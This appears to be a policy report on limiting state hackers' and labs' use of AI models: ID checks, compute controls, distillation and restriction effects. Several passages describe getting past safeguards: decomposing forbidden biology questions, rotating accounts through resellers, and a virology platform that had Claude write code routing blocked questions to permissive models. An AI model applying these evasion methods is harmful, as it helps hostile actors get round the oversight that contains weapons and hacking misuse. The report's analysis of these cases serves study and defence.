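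The experiment measured whether firms asked for documents. Getting more firms to ask would hinder a money launderer who has no convincing papers. It would do much less against a customer working for a state that issues its own documents, because that customer could pass even if every firm followed the rules.

### Why a stable identity still helps

A provider can learn a lot about a customer without knowing their real name, as long as it can tell which requests came from the same person. Linking requests matters because users often split a forbidden job into pieces that look harmless, as the Iranian malware developer and the Yemeni weapons engineers did.

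*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. A simulated attacker had a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses dangerous requests. The weak model broke each forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, asked the strong model those parts and combined the answers. The test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because weak models got them wrong and well-guarded models refused to answer them.

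When the researchers asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it refused nearly all of them and got 1.3% right. When they split the questions up, the attacker got 50.6% right. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score rose from 3% to 46%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the attacker did well above chance but still got roughly half the answers wrong. Both models are well out of date.

The researchers then tried to detect the attacks, first by judging each request separately and then by looking at a user's history. For each user, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and had a model read them together. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the history raised the best detector's score from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller model that the researchers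 had trained for this task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

The better detector would still raise many false alarms. When one request in a hundred was harmful and the researchers set the detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases, only 13% of its alarms were correct, compared with 1.5% without the history. That is far too low for a company to ban people automatically, but the company could use the alarms to decide which accounts its investigators should read or which customers to ask for an ID.

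All of this works only if the attacker stays on one account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 60 harmless-looking requests and the provider would recognise it after seeing 20 of them together. The provider could step in a third of the way through if the attacker used one account, but an attacker who spread the requests evenly over 30 accounts would make only two on each, and no single account would look suspicious.

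Identity checks make those 30 accounts harder to get. Brown and colleagues argue that rotating accounts takes an attacker time and money, and may look suspicious. But the expense may be small. If a borrowed identity costs about $30, as a Worldcoin iris scan does, 30 of them would cost $900, which might deter a student but not a government ministry.

Resellers make the problem worse, because they scatter one customer's requests over many accounts and mix different customers' requests in each. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across accounts, once found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Qian points out that such spam is easy to spot because the requests resemble one another, while an attacker who deliberately spreads out a project can make each request look different. Anthropic says it now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind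 them instead of banning them one at a time.

### The law in December 2026

The checks at Anthropic and OpenAI are company policies, but the US government has proposed a legal duty to run similar checks in cloud computing. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the companies would also have to report when customers used their services to train large AI models, and the department could restrict customers from particular countries.

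In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues compare the proposed rule's checks to those in the financial industry and warn that they could be burdensome. In 2026, the AI policy database AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2025, President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the rule's requirement to report AI training, but the identity checks rest on a separate order that he signed in 2021.

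Even if the rule had taken effect, it would probably have missed most of the users in the published cases, because it covers people who rent computing power and a ChatGPT subscriber doesn't rent any. A rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, has the same limitation. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies, among others.

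Congress had not filled the gap by early December. The main bills on frontier AI focus on testing models and blocking dangerous ones, and none had become law.

### Privacy and the cost to lawful users

Most people who have to prove their identity have done nothing wrong, so applying even a fairly accurate check to every customer can do more harm than good. If one customer in 10,000 works for a hostile state, a check that catches half of these people but wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else would wrongly reject about 200 customers for each one it catches.

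| | Check everyone | Check only suspicious accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| State users among them | 100 | 50 |
| State users caught | 50 | 25 |
| Lawful users rejected | About 10,000 | About 100 |

In this invented example, the suspicious accounts include half of all state users. Checking everyone instead of only those accounts would catch twice as many state users but reject a hundred times as many lawful ones. This is a good reason for Anthropic to check selectively, though careful users such as Qian can then avoid the check altogether.

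Lawful users who lose access may find it hard to appeal. OpenAI won't manually override a verification result or explain further why it rejected someone. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-time customer complains of being locked out even though their ID had passed verification. This is a single complaint on a web forum, but the company's rules make such cases possible. OpenAI also warns that people who have used a device in an unsupported country may still get error messages after they return home.

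ID checks could be especially hard on Chinese people living abroad. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that both Chinese start-ups and big technology firms had been getting around Anthropic's restrictions, and that the new ID check threatened their access. A provider could refuse every Chinese passport, but that would shut out Chinese students in London and engineers in California who are allowed to use the service. If it accepts those passports, it has to rely on weaker signs of where the holder lives and works.

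An identity check also creates a record that someone could steal or demand, including face data, which can't be replaced like a stolen password. Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data and shares it only with its fraud prevention partners or when the law requires it. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also lists templates of facial geometry, which Illinois and some other places treat as biometric data.

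These checks can also harm people who never use Claude. Qian warns that dealers who collect selfies to get past an AI company's verification can resell them to people opening fraudulent bank accounts. The person in the selfie, who may have been paid very little for it, could then suffer the legal consequences.

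## Compute controls, open-weight models and distillation

A state user who loses an American account needs a substitute, and the best one is usually a Chinese model. How good that model is, and how many people can use it, depends partly on advanced chips. Compute controls could therefore leave state users with a worse or more expensive substitute. How well this works depends on what the chips are for:

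| Use | Chips needed | Likely effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands, for weeks or months | Delays the next model |
| Serving a model to a whole country | Tens or hundreds of thousands, permanently | Raises prices or limits use |
| Running a model for one hacking team | Between one and about sixteen | Very little |

If controls halved China's chip supply, its AI companies would have serious trouble, but every hacking team in the country could still have enough.

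### American rules and Chinese supply

In 2026, Chinese customers could order Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though no longer its newest, but conflicting rules made it hard to use. According to Tom's Hardware, regulators required buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data centre market.

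Beijing's instruction gave Chinese companies a reason to use Nvidia chips in other countries. The American licence rule of November 2026 makes this harder by covering data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies. But a hacking team that rents a few chips through a foreign cloud company may use too little computing power for the rule to apply. The proposed identity checks for cloud customers might catch such a team.

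Huawei's Ascend AI chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's in China. Huawei can't make nearly as many chips as Nvidia, partly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories catch up. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times.

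The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses this shortage to argue for keeping the controls. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. If that's right, the controls have a large effect on China's total supply, but the calculation doesn't cover their effect on a police bureau or a hacking group.

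### Can China train a frontier model on its own chips?

One of China's largest AI data centres is a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the rooftop cooling units, worked out how much power the buildings could use and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that about 113,000 Ascend chips are running there, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

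SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity. China may be less far behind than this gap suggests, because a developer may not need a data centre that large to train a strong model. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's internal training data in December 2026 (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

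Horinger could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision normally used for training. Assuming a training run achieves 40% of that, 81,000 H100s perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ in 36 days. At the low end of Cottier and Bye's range, the run would take 80 days. Colossus 2 would take less than three days.

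So chip controls have not kept China below the amount of computing used to train most of the recent Claude models. But a Chinese company could not necessarily train an equally good model at Horinger. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If a Chinese developer needed three times as much computing for the same result, training would take three and a half months instead of 36 days.

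Huawei's chips also come with worse software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But it thinks they can train on domestic chips at extra cost. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* sets out to test that claim, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view, although a model that size isn't necessarily good.

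On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the 10²⁶ figure "really bad news" for international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most Claude models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If they did, the best model China could train at home might be comparable to Anthropic's second tier.

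A final training run is also a small part of what a frontier developer spends on computing. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that presumably paid for serving customers, and some for experiments on how to make the final run efficient. A Chinese company with few chips can afford the final run, but it can't test nearly as many ideas beforehand.

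This is probably the main way chip controls slow Chinese training. They should lengthen the lag between American and Chinese models, which matters to state hackers working on the hardest tasks. But the effect takes months or years to reach those hackers, and the controls don't affect the models they already have.

### Serving a whole country

A model needs chips every time someone uses it, so a state that wants AI in every police station and ministry needs a lot of them, even if it already has a good model. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each of two million officials keeps a fiftieth of a chip busy on average. The state would need 40,000 chips, more than a third of Horinger's, and would have to compete for them with every company in China that also wants AI.

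DeepSeek already can't buy the computing power it needs, according to Shan and Patel's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). They expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips at its own data centre (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026).

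On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling a substantial share of the traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first word of an answer. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and the system had already processed most of the text in the requests, which makes answers faster. But people are using the service, so Huawei's chips can evidently run a modern model well enough for ordinary customers.

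There's little sign yet that the chip shortage has made Chinese models expensive. A long simulated attack costs $1.19 with DeepSeek, and would cost only $3.57 if the shortage tripled the price. A hacking group wouldn't change its plans over that increase, though a ministry paying for millions of requests would notice it.

### What one hacking team needs

A model's parameters have to fit in the chips' memory, so its size largely determines how much hardware a small team needs. At one byte per parameter, a common format, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, is about that size. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers could hold the model and leave plenty of room for the text it is processing.

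Horinger's costs give a rough idea of the price. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion and the power use of its computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about $57,000 and 1.5 kilowatts for each of its 113,000 chips. The monthly figures below spread the hardware cost over four years, assume that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and leave out staff costs.

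| Model size | Ascend chips | Hardware | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 1 | $57,000 | $1,300 |
| 300 billion parameters | 4 | $227,000 | $5,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 | $906,000 | $20,600 |

A small buyer would probably pay more per chip than Huawei does but wouldn't have to build a data centre, so the real cost could easily be half or twice as much. Compressing the model could also save money. At half a byte per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one high-end gaming graphics card, though compression can make a model slightly worse.

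Spending $20,600 a month is trivial for an intelligence service but a lot for a contractor with ten employees. This fits TeamT5's belief that Kimi K3 is too expensive for Chinese hackers to run themselves. However, a contractor could run a smaller model, or its government customer could provide the machine.

Export controls can hardly affect this kind of use. The chips at Horinger alone would be enough for about 7,000 teams with sixteen chips each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Even if controls had prevented 90% of those sales, the rest would have been enough for more than 5,000 such teams. A government short of chips can also give its hackers priority.

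Russia and Iran have no domestic chipmaker comparable to Huawei, but their hackers could smuggle sixteen chips much more easily than 100,000. They may not need to smuggle any. TechNode reported in early December that Huawei Cloud has begun offering computing on Ascend 950 chips outside China. A Russian team that rented these chips would have to trust Huawei with its data.

For most small teams, the main obstacle is labour. Someone has to install the model, keep it running and replace it when a better one appears, and the poor software for Chinese chips makes this harder. DeepSeek has made it somewhat easier by publishing the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, free for anyone to use. It wrote that code for a large commercial service, so a team with one server would still have to do some adapting.

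A small team doesn't save money by running its own large model, because its hardware sits idle most of the time, while a provider keeps its chips busy with many customers' requests. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), DeepSeek calculates that each Ascend chip earns about 118 yuan ($18) an hour at off-peak prices. Running a trillion-parameter model costs the team $20,600 a month, which would pay for about 17,000 simulated attacks through a hosted service at $1.19 each. For the extra money, the team gets privacy and access that no provider can cut off.

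### After the weights are public

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded or cut off anyone's access to them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that users can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. The company can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

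This makes the decision to release weights unusually important, though withholding one model may achieve little if other developers have already released similar ones. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b after concluding that doing so might still add some dangerous ability.

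Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded, but those weights become less useful to hackers as defenders adopt newer models, so stopping future releases would still do some good.

Beijing is in the best position to do that, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. It proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. A Russian or Iranian hacker could therefore still send requests to DeepSeek's own service or download its already published weights. In the draft, Beijing promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports, so it doesn't appear to be planning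 to end them.

### PROMPTSTEAL and the host in the middle

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control the model, but someone else may still be able to cut a user off. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a Russian hacking group attacking Ukraine with malware that queried a language model for instructions while running. Google had never seen malware do this in a real operation before. It calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL and the group APT28, the military intelligence hackers also known as Forest Blizzard.

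PROMPTSTEAL looked like a program for generating images. In the background, it asked the model for Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then ran the commands it received and sent the results to APT28. A competent programmer could have written these commands in minutes, so APT28 didn't need the model to write them. It may have used the model because security products find it harder to recognise commands that the malware doesn't contain.

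The malware sent its requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face, which hosted the model. Google thinks it used stolen access tokens. The model has 32 billion parameters and would fit on a single chip, which Russian military intelligence could surely have obtained.

Alibaba had no account to close, because it had published the weights and was not running the model. Hugging Face could cancel the tokens, which would stop any copy of the malware that depended on them until the hackers supplied new ones. If APT28 had run the same model on its own server, no AI company could have interfered.

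The group may have used a hosting company because stolen tokens cost nothing, or because a connection to Hugging Face looks less suspicious than one to an unknown server in Russia. Either way, PROMPTSTEAL is a poor example of a state running its own model, even though the model was open-weight.

Google had an easier task with PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program it found the same month. PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. Google runs Gemini, so it could disable what the program relied on and improve the model's refusals. Google has not linked PROMPTFLUX to any state.

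### Copying a model through its answers

Chip controls are meant to keep Chinese models behind American ones, but distillation gives Chinese companies a way to catch up using fewer chips. A strong model has already learned to solve difficult tasks, often by making many attempts and keeping what worked. Another developer can avoid much of that effort by training on the model's solutions.

Distillation also gets around chip controls more directly. When Alibaba sends Claude a task, the computation runs on Anthropic's chips, so Alibaba benefits from chips that export rules may stop it from buying.

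In September 2026, Anthropic attributed several large campaigns of this kind to Chinese companies with high confidence. Distilling your own model, or someone else's with permission, is a normal practice. Anthropic objects to these campaigns because the companies used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude without permission. The three best-known companies sent the following traffic:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
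|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured. It targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and ability to carry out long tasks, and at its peak it ran nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. According to Anthropic, Claude's answers helped train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen, the same family as the model used in PROMPTSTEAL.

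Moonshot and DeepSeek got part of their material by relaying their own customers' requests. Neither company commented when journalists asked, and China's commerce ministry rejects the American claims about distillation.

Outsiders can't check which company was behind the accounts or what it did with the answers. There is little doubt that the practice exists, though, because Google has described similar attempts to copy Gemini. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw such attempts by private companies and researchers around the world, but found none by the state hacking groups it tracks. State hackers don't need to copy a model themselves if they can download one that a company has improved this way.

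### How much ability does copying transfer?

Anthropic says its research found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that the copied model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the exchanges are about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic hasn't published figures for any of this, and it has a commercial interest in making the copying look serious.

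The best public numbers come from tests of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes training a much smaller Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The small model scored 72.6% on a difficult American maths competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's solutions, it scored only 47%, so distillation closed more than three-quarters of the gap between that score and R1's.

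Copying worked less well on a test of graduate-level science. The copy scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1 and 55% for the model trained by trial and error, so copying closed less than half of the gap between those two. This is probably because worked solutions teach a method better than they teach facts.

An older study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), found less benefit from training weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. People who read the models' answers thought they were about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed that the models had mostly copied its style and had improved very little at tasks the copied answers didn't cover. The models in the study started out much weaker than today's Qwen, and ChatGPT's answers didn't include long worked reasoning, so DeepSeek's result is probably the better guide to what Alibaba could gain.

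DeepSeek, however, had full access to its own model's reasoning, while Anthropic gives users only a summary of Claude's, partly to make copying less effective. Alibaba collected nearly 190 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek's experiment used, but it didn't necessarily learn 190 times as much. The answers it collected varied in value, and many of the exchanges were probably single steps in longer tasks.

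Copying also can't easily put a Chinese company ahead. The company has to wait for Anthropic to release a model, collect the model's answers and train on them, and by then Anthropic may be close to releasing the next one. All the copied models Anthropic describes were on general sale. It has seen no attempts to copy Mythos, which it doesn't offer to the public.

Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for AI research, including work on new model designs and on the simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Any gains from this research wouldn't have the same limit, because they could include improvements that Claude itself doesn't have. If Claude's advice helped Alibaba choose better experiments, it would also partly make up for having too few chips to run many of them.

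Chip controls and limits on distillation therefore depend on each other. A company with too few chips has more reason to copy other companies' models, and copying undoes some of the shortage's intended effect. The estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind assumes that both measures work. If they do, state hackers will have a weaker DeepSeek model to fall back on and more reason to seek Claude accounts.

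## What restricting a model service changes

A state user who loses an account usually carries on with another model. The marginal value of a restriction is therefore the harm the user was doing minus the harm they can still do with the best alternative. That difference can be close to zero, and a restriction can do more harm than good if it pushes the user to a model that nobody monitors.

### A formula with invented numbers

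A simple formula combines the main considerations:

Marginal value = h × (B − S) + C − O − L

- h is the share of the time that the restriction holds.
- B is the harm the user would do with the blocked model.
- S is the harm the user can do with the best substitute.
- C is the harm the user has no time to do while switching.
- O is the harm the provider could have prevented by continuing to observe the user.
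- L is the harm that comes from refusing lawful users, such as defenders who then fail to find a flaw.

Suppose a hacking team would break into 20 organisations a year with an American model and 14 with a Chinese one. All the American companies block the team, but it regains access through resellers 40% of the time, so h is 0.6. The team loses time rebuilding its tools, which spares one organisation. But the providers can no longer watch the team, so they fail to warn two organisations they would have saved. The same safeguards also stop defenders from protecting one more. The restriction therefore prevents 0.6 × (20 − 14) + 1 − 2 − 1 = 1.6 break-ins a year.

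The result depends heavily on the substitute:

| Situation | Break-ins with the best substitute | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| All American companies block the team | 14 | 1.6 |
| Only one company blocks it, so it uses another American model | 19 | −1.4 |
| All block it, but Chinese models have caught up | 20 | −2 |
| All block it, and Chinese models are very poor at its work | 4 | 7.6 |

If three American companies sell comparable models and one already restricts access, a second company doing the same achieves little, because the team can still use the third. Most of the benefit comes when the last company joins. The −1.4 figure is slightly too pessimistic, though, because the other American company could also watch the team and warn its victims.

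Stricter enforcement prevents few additional break-ins when a substitute is nearly as good as the restricted model. Raising h from 0.6 to 0.9 would prevent 4.8 more break-ins when Chinese models are very poor at the work, but only 0.3 more when another American model is available.

### What blocked users did next

Nobody knows the real values for any state user, but a few cases give a rough idea of how long restrictions hold and what users replace the model with.

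The virology platform got around two restrictions. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants wanted to study changes that would help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, helped take down the relays it used, and informed other affected AI companies.

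The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. It also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

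The ban therefore had an h close to zero. The classifier held much better, but it covered only Claude, and other companies' models answered the questions it blocked. Anthropic doesn't say how good those answers were, so it's impossible to tell how much the classifier achieved. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results, which emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost.

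A bird flu researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve was less successful at getting around the safeguards. The researcher was planning experiments on how a highly lethal strain adapts to mammals. The regional ban didn't stop the researcher from exchanging thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. But classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these weaker models provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

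If that was the researcher's only source of AI help, the classifiers prevented a lot of uplift. But Anthropic can see only what people ask Claude. The researcher may have used Claude for the clerical work and taken the harder questions to another company's model, as the virology platform did.

Zhipu, the Beijing company also known as Z.ai, is the clearest case of a user changing targets because of safeguards. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it tried to use distillation to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought both had weaker safeguards.

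Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade answers from the other company's model. Zhipu probably had little to learn from Opus, since its previous model, GLM-5.2, already matched Opus 4.6 on the UK institute's short hacking tasks. Anthropic doesn't name the other company, and it has an interest in presenting a competitor's safeguards as weaker. But if Anthropic's account is right, it protected its own model while Zhipu got much of what it wanted from the other company's model, as in the example where only one company blocks the team.

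The attempt to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, did not need a strong model. When ChatGPT refused to help in October 2025, the user already had a six-part plan. A later status report covered five of the parts, including accusations of far-right links and complaints about American tariffs. OpenAI found matching memes and hashtags online, apparently made without its models.

The refusal probably did little to hinder the campaign, but there was also little harm to prevent. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most successful meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Those removals probably hindered the campaign more than losing a chatbot's advice did.

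### Are states like burglars?

Criminologists have tested whether blocking one opportunity for crime moves the crime elsewhere, mostly for ordinary offences such as burglary and car theft. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting.

They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations, according to the 2017 reprint of their review. In 27%, they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits" in which crime also fell in places or at times that the measure didn't target. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, spatial displacement tended to be smaller than the overall gain.

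The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using these figures only as a general guide, because many of the studies had weak designs. A later review by CREST, a British security research centre, found some displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55%) and diffusion of benefits in 30 of 33. The 55% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 26%, because CREST counted a study if it found displacement in even one of several places it examined.

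Displacement, where someone who is blocked switches to another option, is much more likely with state hackers than with burglars. A burglar who finds a stronger lock may give up for the night, because trying another house takes effort and increases the risk of getting caught. A state hacker is paid to pursue a target that someone else chose, has a budget, and can switch to another model without leaving the desk.

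Terrorist groups may be a better comparison because they also have organisations and long-term aims. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes a one-for-one shift from hijackings to other complex attacks, such as hostage takings.

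Even organised groups don't always switch targets when security tightens. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 had pushed attacks onto American targets abroad, and their results did not support this.

Restrictions can also change who takes part in a crime. CREST reports that new security measures at the port of Rotterdam led cocaine traffickers to rely on port employees, who could supply access cards or bypass checks. Resellers of Claude accounts do something similar when they pay people to pass identity checks for them.

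The closest parallel to AI resellers may be websites that customers pay to knock other websites offline. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after police seized the web addresses of 49 such sites in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. More than half of the first group returned, typically within a day, and all of the second group did, typically within two days.

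The sites came back as fast as the virology platform did, but with 80 to 90% fewer visitors. The first round of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40% for about six weeks at most, and the second round had hardly any effect. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' post on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, argues that driving out casual users would be worthwhile even if committed criminals stayed.

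Driving out casual users, such as police analysts and small contractors who use an American model for convenience, prevents less than deterring a casual burglar. A deterred burglar commits no burglary that night, but an analyst can write the same report with DeepSeek.

### Withheld models and trusted access

A company can also keep its strongest model away from the public. According to SC Media, Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 200 organisations through Project Glasswing. In June 2026, it released Fable 5, which has Mythos's abilities but blocks requests about hacking and certain other subjects, or passes them to a weaker model. It reserved a version with fewer safeguards for trusted users.

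A trusted access programme improves two terms in the formula. The restriction lasts longer because a hacker can't simply buy an account, and lawful users lose less because they can apply for access. In October 2026, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers covering its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Applicants have to identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and confirm that they follow certain security rules.

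OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which requires stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful models. But OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues against limiting such models to a few partners. OpenAI points out that attackers already benefit from weaker models. It also expects other developers to catch up soon, so it wants as many trusted defenders as possible to use the more powerful models before then.

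Both companies think withholding a model gives defenders a temporary head start. On the UK institute's figures, Chinese models catch up on hacking in four to seven months. The companies disagree about how many defenders need the model during that time. If the most dangerous flaws are in a few widely used products, 200 well-chosen organisations could fix many of them for everyone. If hackers mostly get in through outdated systems at hospitals and water companies, those organisations need help too. OpenAI admits that many of them couldn't run such a model themselves, and plans to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries.

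Each new participant also gives hackers another way in. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 18% with 200 participants and over 99% with 5,000. Attackers have already tried to get access. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, according to Anthropic.

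Anthropic now thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology abilities. One reason is that a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application, which took about an hour to write, proposed studying how the viruses evade the immune system, with the stated aim of weakening them. The classifier allowed this, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

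A classifier can't predict what a scientist will do with an answer. Knowing the scientist's institution helps, but it isn't always enough. The bird flu researcher worked at an apparently credible institution, so a programme that checked only professional credentials might have approved the application. The people running the programme would also have to decide which governments to trust with that kind of research.

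### Why Anthropic has found no hackers on Fable

Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos up to August 2026. All the hacking operations it described used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic classifies Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills as distillation rather than malicious cyber activity.

Part of this result follows from how Fable works. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so a hacker who got help after asking Fable would often have got it from Opus.

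Fable had also been available for less than three months when the period ended. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the models returned around 1 July, after the United States had imposed export controls in response to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The period ended about two months later.

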